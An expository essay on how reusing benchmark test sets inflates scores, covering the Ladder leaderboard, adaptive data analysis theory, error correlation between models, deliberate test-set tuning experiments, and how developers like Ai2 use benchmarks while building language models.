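If the trouble comes from the many paths that a developer's work could take in response to scores, one remedy is to give the developer fewer different responses. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose. It is a rule for running a contest leaderboard, and it works as follows:

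1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the best score so far by more than the step, round the new score to a multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

A contestant whose submission falls short learns only that it fell short, not by how much. Between records the feedback is always the same, so it can't lead the contestant to different next submissions, and with a step of five points there can be only about 20 records in all. Blum and Hardt use this to show that the leaderboard's error is at most proportional to ((log *k*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the contestant uses the feedback. They also prove that no leaderboard can do better than √((log *k*)/*n*) in the worst case. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between these bounds with a randomised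 version whose error shrinks as 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3).

These results describe growth rates and guarantee little for small tests. With 500 items and 10,000 submissions, the expression in Blum and Hardt's bound comes to about 26 points even before multiplying by a constant.

In practice the Ladder did much better than that. Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets its own step size. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference. They tried the majority-vote attack on a simulated contest with 4,000 leaderboard items. An ordinary leaderboard showed strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from picking the luckiest of the random sheets. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo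 quality. The Ladder changed the ranking very little, and in the final top ten only sixth and eighth place swapped. This shows that the rule doesn't spoil a normal contest, but not that it protects against overfitting, because the original contest had seen little of it.

The Ladder stops people from combining many small hints, but it doesn't stop lucky scores from setting records. If 10,000 equally good models are scored in random order on the 500-item test, about ten will set a record, however small. Even with a sensible step, the leaderboard will end several points too high, whether the models come from one company or a thousand.

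Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best "effectively simulate our algorithm", the Ladder. This might explain why open benchmarks that don't use the Ladder have lasted so well. The explanation doesn't depend on the number of analysts, because the theorem covers a single analyst with unlimited submissions. A lone company that ignored every result except a clear record would therefore have the same protection as a crowd.

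The best case for the second line of the argument probably depends on how a crowd shares its results. If researchers publish only clear improvements, as Hardt and Recht's leaderboard principle holds, something like a Ladder filters the feedback that passes between teams, and each team sees unfiltered scores only for its own few queries. A single developer running the same queries would see all 10,000 scores, which would otherwise have been split among a thousand teams. This reasoning is plausible, but it extends Blum and Hardt's theorem, which doesn't cover cases where some feedback passes through a Ladder and some doesn't.

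A developer that logs every run and uses the log has more feedback than the Ladder would give. An ablation tests what an ingredient contributes, so a run that falls five points short of the record can be as informative as one that beats it. The Ladder would return the same number for every run below the record. The developer couldn't distinguish a slight loss from a severe one, or tell which of two such runs was better, and such comparisons are a large part of choosing a data mix. If Lambert is right that benchmark numbers settle every training decision, many of those decisions depend on scores that the Ladder would have hidden.

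A company still gets some of the Ladder's protection, even though its log contains every score, if it adopts a change only when the gain is clearly larger than the noise and its staff ignore smaller differences. This would be easier with one overall score than with several because, as Allouah and Duchi explain, far more runs set a record when there are many definitions of "best".

### Analysts who forget

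Another explanation for the mild effects of reuse is that people don't make full use of what they have seen. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model this mathematically by representing an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with each new result and determines the next query.

Their "progressive" analyst is forgetful. With every new result, the influence of the earlier state shrinks by at least a factor λ between 0 and 1. (This λ is unrelated to the reliability in the formula above.) After *t* queries, the error is at most about √(*K* · (log *t*)/*n*), where *K* acts as the length of the analyst's memory and, leaving out constants, equals

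log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

*K* is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9, about 460 at 0.99, and about 6,900 at 0.999. An analyst who forgets at a steady rate can therefore keep making queries with little further harm. But if an analyst makes 10,000 queries and forgets only 0.1% each time, their memory is nearly as long as the whole project, and the bound rises back towards √(*t*/*n*).

Zrnic and Hardt also describe a "conservative" analyst, who relies on early results and gives new ones less and less weight. For this analyst too, the error can grow very slowly with the number of queries, provided the server adds some noise to its answers. Both types of analyst resemble people with well-known biases, but the paper's worked examples are mostly algorithms, such as gradient descent with shrinking steps. Zrnic and Hardt did not study how researchers remember their experiments.

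Zrnic and Hardt show that an analyst who sees only the last few queries and answers can overfit as badly as one who sees them all, because recent queries can encode the older ones. Their guarantee for progressive analysts likewise requires a memory of limited precision, because an analyst with unlimited precision could still recover older information however much it had faded.

This is a serious obstacle to applying the theory to model development. Even if a company deletes its logs every month, its training recipe still contains every change it kept because of an earlier score, and the next experiment starts from that recipe. A company that keeps and consults its logs is even less like the forgetful analyst.

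Developers may not use the records they keep. Results from last year's smaller model may be of little use for this year's, and staff leave. The anchored analyst may also be a fair description of some projects, if the main decisions come early and later scores lead only to small adjustments. How often this happens depends on developers' habits, which can't be determined from a theorem.

Private test results are less likely to influence later work in a crowd than at a single developer, because a new team can't use earlier teams' results that it has never seen. It does inherit whatever those teams published, including recipes that succeeded partly through luck on the test.

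### Charging for adaptivity

Two groups have calculated how this separation between users affects the amount of test data needed. Hubis and colleagues built a system that monitors developers for overfitting and calculates how many labelled test items it needs. After each new model, it returns one of five signals showing roughly how far the model's score on the developer's open examples differs from its score on the hidden test.

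Hubis and colleagues ask for 99 per cent confidence and, at the strictest signal, an error of at most one point. One developer who submits ten successive models then needs about 100,000 test items. If two developers submit five each and don't communicate, 71,000 are enough, because there are fewer possible sequences of signals. Ten rounds with five possible signals allow almost ten million sequences, whereas two separate runs of five rounds allow 3,125 each. In Hubis and colleagues' words, the second developer can "forget" the first one's history. If no model depended on feedback, 38,000 items would be enough.

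The example supports the second line of the argument, but it has a weakness. Hubis and colleagues imagine the second developer starting from a checkpoint that the first one made. If the first developer reached that checkpoint by following the signals, the checkpoint carries some of the feedback into the second developer's run, and the two runs are no longer separate.

In another of their results, however, splitting up the queries doesn't help. This version of the system reports only the worst overfitting so far, so its signal can move in just one direction. By their approximation, it needs about 38,000 items for a single developer, and dividing the work between two developers doesn't lower that number. When feedback is as sparse as the Ladder's, a lone developer is already about as safe as a crowd, though splitting up the queries does help when feedback is more detailed.

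*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proposes charging users for the harm they do. The server holds two hidden samples and scores each model on both. If the scores roughly agree, it returns one of them with a little noise added, for a small fee that falls over time. If they disagree, the model has probably overfitted to one sample, and the user who submitted it pays a high price. That money buys new samples three times as large, and the old data becomes public training material.

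The test data needed for a given accuracy grows only as log *M* when someone makes *M* queries without reacting to any scores, but it can grow as fast as about √*M* when the queries are linked, meaning that they build on one another. A server with many users needs roughly √*M* + log *T* test items, where *M* is the number of linked queries by one user and *T* is the total number of queries from all users. This expression comes to about 12 for 1,000 separate users who make ten linked queries each, and about 109 for one user who makes 10,000. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the lone user needs about nine times as much test data for the same accuracy.

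That is the clearest theoretical support for the view that concentration matters, but it describes a worst case. The constants are so large that, on a 500-item test, the formula doesn't cover even one adaptive query. Woodworth and colleagues call the constants pessimistic and expect that a tighter analysis would reduce them. The comparison also assumes noisy answers, whereas a company gets raw scores from its own evaluations. With raw scores, the general worst-case bound requires data in proportion to *M* itself, which makes the difference between ten linked queries and 10,000 even larger.

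Woodworth and colleagues' server doesn't need to identify its users. If one analyst builds on another's answers, the two count as a single user in the theory, even if they have separate accounts. The researchers doubt that organisers could ever keep contestants apart, since people open extra accounts, work in groups and read published results. They mention that such adaptation apparently played a role in the Netflix Prize, where the final test results were significantly worse than the leaderboard results even though thousands of teams had taken part.

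By this definition, counting companies is the wrong way to measure concentration. A thousand teams that share every result count as one user, and a single company would count as several if its departments never saw each other's scores or any models selected using those scores.

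## Why heavy tuning often does little harm

A single team can score thousands of models on one test set and still overfit very little. That possibility is the best reason to doubt the second line of the argument, that the good record is partly due to the way a crowd spreads its queries.

### Models that fail on the same items

The best of 10,000 equally good models scores 7.9 points too high on a 500-item test if the models' errors are independent. But real models share many of their errors. The 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* agreed on 85 per cent of the images on average, compared with the 62 per cent expected by chance.

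A short calculation turns agreement into inflation. If two models have the same accuracy *p* and agree on a share *a* of the items, the correlation between their results is

ρ = 1 − (1 − *a*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

The numerator of the fraction is how often the models disagree, and the denominator is how often they would disagree if their mistakes were independent. The ImageNet models had an average accuracy of 75.6 per cent. Independent models with that accuracy would disagree on about 37 per cent of the images, but these disagreed on 15 per cent, so ρ is about 0.59.

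Some of each model's luck is then shared, because an easy sample of images lifts every score, and this part can't affect which model comes first. Picking the highest score selects only for the luck particular to each model. If the errors of every pair of models have the same correlation ρ, the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. This factor is about 0.64 for the ImageNet models and about 0.22 for models with 70 per cent accuracy that agree on 98 per cent of the items.

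On the 500-item test, with equally good models at 70 per cent, this gives the following inflation in percentage points:

| Agreement between models | Correlation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent) | 0 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| 85% | 0.64 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 98% | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

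This reverses the second line of the argument. One company's checkpoints and ablations are presumably more alike than the models of a thousand separate teams. If the company's candidates agree on 98 per cent of the items and the crowd's on 85 per cent, the company's best of 10,000 will score 1.7 points too high and the crowd's 4.7.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* also looked at candidates from a single project. The researchers trained 320 versions of one network on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen settings and saved ten checkpoints of each. They kept the 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50 per cent accuracy and found that these too agreed far more than chance would predict. They then ran an automated architecture search. Twenty randomly chosen configurations from the search agreed on 97.5 per cent of the items on average, and the twenty highest-scoring ones agreed on 97.6 per cent.

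That last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the twenty random configurations had an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent, and at that level even models with independent mistakes would agree on about 94 per cent of the items. The correlation comes to about 0.60 and the inflation factor to 0.64, the same as for the assorted ImageNet models. By this measure, the search's candidates were no more alike than networks from different companies. High accuracy did more than similarity to protect the scores, because a model that is nearly always right has less room to gain from luck.

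Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to MMLU. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models are more similar to each other, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

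Neither result gives the correlation that the formula needs, because both measures also depend on which wrong answer a model picks. But models that pick the same wrong answers probably fail on many of the same questions, so the protection seen on ImageNet likely extends to language models and may be stronger for the best ones.

### Where similarity stops helping

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measures the benefit by how many models researchers can safely test. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard calculation guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the scores of 257,397 models will all lie within one point of their true accuracies. Taking the 85 per cent agreement into account raises that number about fourfold. It rises to 100 million if we also assume that every image is either easy for all the models or one on which they err independently. Arora and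 Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that this assumption is difficult to verify. *Model Similarity* acknowledges that real models don't err independently on the harder images, but argues that this probably makes the test set even safer.

All three numbers apply to models that researchers fixed in advance. A theorem also covers adaptive selection, but it requires that every model the developer might have built, after any sequence of scores, resemble one of a small set of representative models. The twenty configurations from the architecture search come from the one path the search took, so their similarity doesn't show that such a set exists.

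The distinction matters because small steps can add up. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, keeps the highest scorer, makes ten variants of that, and continues for ten rounds. Each variant changes the outcome on a random 1 per cent of the 500 items, without making the model truly better or worse. The variants in each round agree with one another on about 98 per cent of the items, so luck adds only 0.7 points in the first round. But the next variants keep nearly all of the winner's lucky answers. After all ten rounds, or 100 queries, the score is about six points too high on average, compared with 1.1 points for the best of 100 equally similar models chosen in a single round and 5.1 for the best of 100 independent models.

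Real development does less harm than this, because some changes are actual improvements and a sensible developer ignores gains of half a point on 500 items. Still, similarity between the candidates at each step offers little protection to a developer who takes many steps.

### Many possible answers

A different kind of damage comes from working out the hidden answers, as the majority vote does on a yes-or-no test. This is harder when each item has many possible answers. On a test with 1,000 possible labels, random answers are right on about one item in a thousand. You can then tell from a high score only that a few of the answers are correct, not which ones, and each wrong answer rules out only one of the 1,000 labels.

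Feldman and colleagues proved that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain at most about √(*k*/(*nm*)) in accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms, where *k* is the number of queries, *n* the number of items and *m* the number of possible labels. This bound holds when *k* is small compared with *n*/*m*. An attacker therefore needs at least roughly 500 times as many queries to do the same harm on a 1,000-label test as on a two-label one.

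Developers do know something about the labels, however, which shrinks the effective value of *m*. In Feldman and colleagues' attack on ImageNet, the attacker had the outputs of a network with 75.1 per cent accuracy. Using the network's probabilities for all 1,000 labels gained 0.4 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images about which the network was least confident raised the gain to 1.4 points, and considering only its top two labels for each of those images raised it to 3.0.

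For language models, this protection varies with the format. MMLU offers four options, and a strong model can often reduce them to two, which makes it nearly a yes-or-no test. A mathematics problem with a free numerical answer leaves more answers plausible. The number of options does not reduce the inflation from keeping the highest scorer in either format. That inflation depends on how often the models are right and how long the test is, so for models with 70 per cent accuracy on tests of equal length, it is the same whether each item has two possible answers or a thousand.

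### Short recipes

Arora and Zhang's explanation starts from the length of a model's description. If someone can describe a model in *b* bits, it is one of at most 2^*b* such models. The usual bound on the gap between test error and true error, which grows with the logarithm of the number of models, then applies to all of them at once. The gap is at most about √(*b*/*n*) times a small constant, where *n* is the number of test examples. This bound does not depend on the number of queries or developers.

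A modern network has millions of adjustable weights, so a description that listed them would be far too long for the guarantee to mean anything. Arora and Zhang instead describe the recipe for training the network. They imagine an expert referee who has slept like Rip van Winkle since the test set was created, and who knows everything that anyone knew then but nothing discovered since. The description must give this referee enough detail to reproduce the result from the public training data. "Train with momentum 0.9" adds only a few bits, because the technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalisation adds about 100 bits, because researchers invented it later and may have adopted it partly for its results on the test images.

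Arora and Zhang estimate that ResNet-152, Microsoft's 152-layer network, can be described in between 426 and 1,032 bits. The lower figure counts English at one bit per character and leaves out AlexNet's training procedure, treating it as older than the test set. The higher figure counts ten bits per word and includes that procedure. ResNet-152's measured error was 4.49 per cent, where an image counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. The bound puts its true error below 7.39 per cent with the shorter description and below 9.49 per cent with the longer one, so reusing the test set can have hidden at most about three to five percentage points of error.

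Within this framework, picking a lucky model can't do much harm because the choice takes few bits to describe. Naming one checkpoint out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, compared with hundreds for the recipe. Bertran and colleagues use the same idea in their argument about recipes that fit into a few words.

The guarantee is much weaker on small tests. With 426 bits and Hoeffding's inequality, the same reasoning allows a gap of up to about 10 points on MMLU and 55 on a test of 500 items. The real gaps may be far smaller, but the bound can't rule out the few points of inflation at issue for frontier developers. A frontier model's recipe is also likely to be longer than ResNet-152's, since it includes many decisions about which data to use and in what proportions. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the referee retrains the model on data that carry no information about the test items, so it doesn't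 cover contamination.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Direct experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect than these bounds. Fregonara and colleagues tested eight kinds of model on each of their five benchmarks and repeated their 30-setting search 30 times for each kind. They drew new training, validation and test sets from the same pool of examples for each search.

The validation and test sets were random halves of the same leftover examples. A winner picked by test score should therefore be no better on fresh data, on average, than one picked by validation score, so the gap between their test scores is a fair estimate of how much selection inflates the score. The table compares this gap with the inflation expected from picking the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors, calculated from each benchmark's average accuracy and approximate test set size.

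| Benchmark | Task | Test items | Average gain (points) | Gain if equally good and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Simplified digits | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| CoLA | Judging grammar | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The real gains were between a quarter and a half of the worst case. Both similarity and true differences in quality would produce this reduction, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In nearly half of the searches on CIFAR-10, the two rules chose either the same setting or different settings with equal test scores, so tuning on the test set gained nothing.

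Fregonara and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 new pictures that Recht and colleagues had collected. The winners picked by validation score averaged 86.16 per cent, and those picked by test score averaged 86.12 per cent. The advantage that the winners picked by test score had on the old pictures had disappeared, as we would expect if it was due to luck.

They describe the effect as mild because, for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated searches. That comparison is a little generous, because variation between searches lowers scores as often as it raises them and so averages out, whereas tuning on the test set always raises them. Much of the variation also came from drawing new data, which doesn't happen on a benchmark with fixed items. A reader of a single published score doesn't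 know how much search variation or tuning affected it.

When every model had the same advantage, the eight models ranked in the same order under both rules on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, and the models in each pair were within 0.3 points of each other. The top model was always the same.

Each search tried only 30 settings, and none used earlier scores to choose later settings. Fregonara and colleagues call random search "a weak adaptive querier" and say that manual tuning or smarter search programs could produce larger gaps. When they raised the budget to 100 settings for one model, with test sets of 10,000 items, the gain stayed small. But 100 settings is still few compared with thousands of checkpoints and ablations, and the experiment did not test how small steps accumulate.

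### When the search goes too far

A longer search can also leave a developer with a worse model as well as an inflated score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the true performance lost when a search replaces an earlier setting with a worse one. Suppose a search starts at a true accuracy of 75 per cent, reaches a setting with 80, then switches to one with 79 because it scores higher on the validation data. The switch loses one of the five points gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value of 1 or more means the search has lost all its progress.

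Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven collections of tuning records, in which a validation set stands in for the reused test set and separate data show the true result. They set aside the 38.5 per cent of runs in which tuning had hardly improved the true result. Of the rest, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their gains. About 10 per cent lost all their gains. The collections differed greatly. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed overtuning and more than 15 per cent showed severe overtuning.

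They examined one collection more closely, with 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the increase levelled off. Using larger datasets and averaging over several splits of the data both reduced overtuning.

Tuning inflated validation scores more consistently than it led to bad choices of model. Using a statistical model, Schneider and colleagues estimate that with 500 examples, 100 of them for validation, the final gap between validation and test accuracy is about three points for a simple linear method and five for CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. With 5,000 examples, the gaps fall to about half a point and two and a half. These gaps may understate the inflation because the researchers retrained each chosen model on all the data before testing it, which tends to improve its test result.

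The same collection includes search programs that use all their earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is closer to concentrated selection. In searches of up to 250 settings, two such programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but lost about a quarter less when they overtuned. One of them also found settings that did slightly better on new data. Schneider and colleagues report that Schröder and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on 64 datasets and found that the program that learned from its scores produced slightly better models and more inflated validation scores. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking the winner, but the inflation from adapting to earlier scores could persist.

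A frontier developer that tunes hard on a benchmark can likewise get a better model and still publish a score that is too high. But these searches covered only a few settings of mostly small models, with hundreds of queries at most. They give little basis for predicting how inflated scores become after years of work on the same tests, when developers also redesign the models and change the training data.

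### One tuned model among honest rivals

The stable rankings depended on every model having been tuned on the test set. Two models changed places when Fregonara and colleagues tuned all 40 this way. But when they used the test-tuned score for one model at a time and kept its rivals' validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 moved up in the ranking.

Leaderboards for predicting the properties of drugs provide a test of this outside the laboratory. The Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets, runs 22 of them for ADMET (a compound's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity), and anyone can download the test answers. For *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) entered honest and deliberately overfitted versions of their company's own model. They chose the honest versions' chemical features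 and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data, which means repeatedly holding out one part of those data and training on the rest. For the overfitted versions, they chose them using the test data.

The honest versions reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards and the overfitted versions on ten, including five first places. Some of the largest moves were these:

| Leaderboard | Honest score | Honest rank | Overfitted score | Overfitted rank |
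|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | 0.860 | 16 | 0.942 | 2 |
| Clearance by liver microsomes | 0.554 | 14 | 0.631 | 1 |
| Ames test for mutations | 0.842 | 10 | 0.872 | 1 |
| Breakdown by the enzyme CYP3A4 | 0.638 | 9 | 0.666 | 2 |

In the last row, a gain of less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to move up seven places. Even the honest ranks are slightly affected by selection, because Koleiev and colleagues report the best of three versions on each leaderboard.

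This was deliberate tuning at full strength, so it shows what is possible more than what is usual. Koleiev and colleagues also found two entries where something similar had happened by accident. A wrong function call had reshuffled all the data before tuning, which put some test compounds in the validation set. After they corrected the error, one entry fell from first to third on its leaderboard and the other from second to eighth.

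But tuning on the test set didn't make an average model unbeatable. On seven of the 22 leaderboards, the overfitted version ranked no higher than the version that wasn't tuned on the test set. MapLight, a public method, was in the top three on 17 leaderboards, more than any other method. It used the same chemical features for all of them, so tuning to each test is an unlikely explanation for its success. Heavy selection on test scores by a single developer can therefore decide the order of models that are close in quality, but it does little to close a large gap.

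## How frontier developers use benchmarks during development

The third line of the argument is the factual claim that frontier developers score very many checkpoints and ablations on the same benchmarks they later report. The most detailed public evidence comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle that is not a frontier developer. Ai2 trains the Olmo language models and publishes their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The larger one took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors.

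The team also used scores earlier, to choose its benchmarks. It collected 23,000 results from 70 outside models, grouped the tasks that ranked those models similarly, and dropped tasks that were too noisy to guide decisions. This left a development suite of 43 tasks, more than four times as many as for the previous Olmo. The team also set aside a withheld suite of four more benchmarks, meaning that it did not run the new models on them before release.

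### Choosing the training data with small models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on nearly six trillion tokens (word fragments), and its developers had to decide how much of this text should be code, science, politics and so on. To choose a mixture, they trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and scored them all. Their rule of thumb was to train five small models for every category of data. Three rounds covered 24 topics of web pages, the programming languages in a collection of code, and 24 topics of academic papers. With 15 programming languages, the rule implies more than 300 small models.

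Models this small score at about chance on many multiple-choice questions, so their accuracy is of little use. The team instead measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte of answer text. This measure starts to improve long before accuracy does.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for the same method in a simulated project, where the training data changed five times and ended up with 64 categories. Recalculating all the proportions after every change took 832 small models. Keeping the earlier proportions where possible took 216 and achieved 95 per cent of the improvement. At 52 tasks per model, the 832 models would produce more than 43,000 scores.

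Luck affects this search less than the counts suggest. For each task, the developers fit a curve that predicts the score from the proportions of data, and then calculate which mixture has the best average prediction. One small model's luck moves the curve only slightly. Chen and colleagues also tried using the top-scoring small model's mixture, and the larger model trained on it did worse.

Chance still affects the choice of mixture. The mixture with the best predicted score produced a worse billion-parameter model than one kept closer to the natural proportions of the data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the curves and in the step from small models to large ones. Searching hard for the best value of a noisy estimate selects for errors as well as real advantages, much as choosing the highest test score does. Here, though, the main effect is a worse large model rather than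 an inflated score, because the large model's score comes from a new training run.

### Auditions for datasets

Late in training, the Olmo 3 team trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills, a stage called midtraining. To test a dataset, the team usually trained a partly trained model on five billion tokens from it mixed with five billion of ordinary web text, then compared the result with a model trained only on web text. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources in 80 such trials and kept five.

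The team also combined promising datasets into full mixtures over five rounds. It scored each resulting model before and after brief training to follow instructions. The average score on the development suite rose from 49.7 in the first round to 53.1 in the fifth.

Model builders are commonly advised to test each change before keeping it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, has the rule "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." A developer who follows this rule takes many small steps, adding each change that works to the baseline for the next test. Similarity between candidates protects a benchmark least when developers work this way. The guide recommends using tests that can tell setups apart early on, because otherwise "we risk chasing noise", and warns that published reports show only what worked.

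### Picking the checkpoint

After midtraining, developers teach a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Ettinger and colleagues chose the data for this stage by adding one kind at a time to a base of 100,000 examples and comparing benchmark scores. Adding prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a set length, raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model meets such requirements, from 35.7 to 70.4. The MMLU score also rose, from 52.4 to 64.1, so the benefit was not limited to IFEval.

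For the 32-billion-parameter model, they then compared four learning rates. They used the evaluation suite to decide which checkpoints to keep, and a set of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests", to help make the final choice. The chosen model was a weighted average of two checkpoints. It then went through two more stages of training, including a second sweep of learning rates. When they developed the recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model, evaluation used 10 to 20 per cent of the computing budget.

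The team also used benchmark scores to choose between whole training runs. It ran midtraining twice on the 32-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, then averaged the two sets of weights. The merged model scored 69.7 in mathematics, against 66.8 and 65.4 for the two original models, and the team kept it because of gains like this.

The published results tables report scores on the same benchmarks used for these decisions. Olmo 3 therefore meets both conditions that the third line leaves out.

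### Hundreds of runs or thousands?

The counts that Ettinger and colleagues give add up to several hundred training runs, most of them tiny. They don't give a total for the checkpoints they scored, which could be much higher. Ai2 can score thousands. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues evaluated 3,200 intermediate checkpoints from 20 models with a billion parameters each, though to study how noisy benchmarks are, not to choose a model.

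No comparable count seems to be public for closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claim that they run thousands of queries rests on what smaller developers do with less computing power. The inference is reasonable, since more staff and processors usually mean more experiments. Lambert's course slides describe benchmark-driven decisions as normal practice, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because he also co-wrote *Olmo 3*. In a commercial example, the developers of GitHub's Copilot editing model shipped the checkpoints that scored highest on a 19-item test, but one small model isn't enough to show how a frontier company works.

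Hugging Face advises teams not to test every possible setting, and to ask first whether a change would help their particular use. The number of benchmark queries therefore depends on judgement as well as computing power, and a well-funded company with strong prior knowledge might run fewer trials per decision than a newcomer.

### How large the tests are

A given number of queries can do more harm to a short test than to a long one. The table lists some benchmarks that developers have reported scores on in 2025 and 2026. The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for accuracy *p* on *n* items, is the typical distance between a model's score and its long-run accuracy.

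| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Standard error at 80% | Standard error at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Computer tasks by typed command | 89 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 164 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 500 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
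| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 541 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 2,500 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | College-level questions | 14,042 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Several of the harder tests have fewer than 1,000 items, partly because experts must write the questions or build a working environment for each task. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so its good record under repeated use is a poor guide to how well GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, will hold up. If a developer picked the top scorer from 100 independent models that each had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the winner's score would be about 0.8 points too high on MMLU and about seven points too high on GPQA Diamond.

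Real candidates are more alike than that, and developers rarely choose by a single benchmark. If a developer chose among the 100 models by their average score on 43 unrelated and equally noisy tasks, the inflation in the chosen model's score on each task would be smaller by a factor of √43, or about 6.6. It would be roughly one point on GPQA Diamond.

A model's score also varies between runs on the same items, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Ettinger and colleagues scored 14 models three times each. The standard deviation between runs averaged 1.5 points on GPQA, 0.9 on IFEval and 0.2 on MMLU. For the 2024 AIME problems, they averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. But extra attempts don't make the 30 problems more representative of competition mathematics, so a model's AIME score can be very stable and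 still be several points from its long-run accuracy.

### What survives retraining

The strongest objection to the third line is that developers don't release their ablations. They use them to select a recipe, and then train the final model afresh, often at a much larger size. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model. The score of an ablation has four parts:

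ablation score = recipe's true accuracy + recipe's fit to these items + luck of this training run + luck of this evaluation

Retraining replaces the last two parts with new draws that are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Only the recipe's advantages carry over, including any accidental fit to the test items. Suppose a developer picks the best of 100 equally good recipes on a 500-item test, and its score is 5.1 points too high. If the recipe's fit to the items accounts for a tenth of the variance in the errors, only about half a point of that excess will remain after retraining.

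Nobody seems to have measured that share for frontier models. Bertran and colleagues came closest. They let an AI agent improve a model on each of eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, using scores from a validation set. A second program then summarised each successful recipe in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent had to rebuild the model from only this summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model matched the original's validation score. For a small language model, 16 tokens were enough to specify the network size, optimiser, batch size and a few other choices.

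This supports the objection, but it is not precise enough to rule out inflation of a point or two. A rebuilt model counted as a match if its score was no more than 5 per cent worse than the original's. On an accuracy of 90, that allows a loss of 4.5 points, which could hide all the inflation at issue. The validation sets were also large, with between 5,000 and 50,000 examples for most tasks, so chance could do little to raise the scores of the selected recipes. The agents' scores on separate hold-out data stayed close to their validation scores throughout, which is better evidence that the recipes had not overfitted the validation data much.

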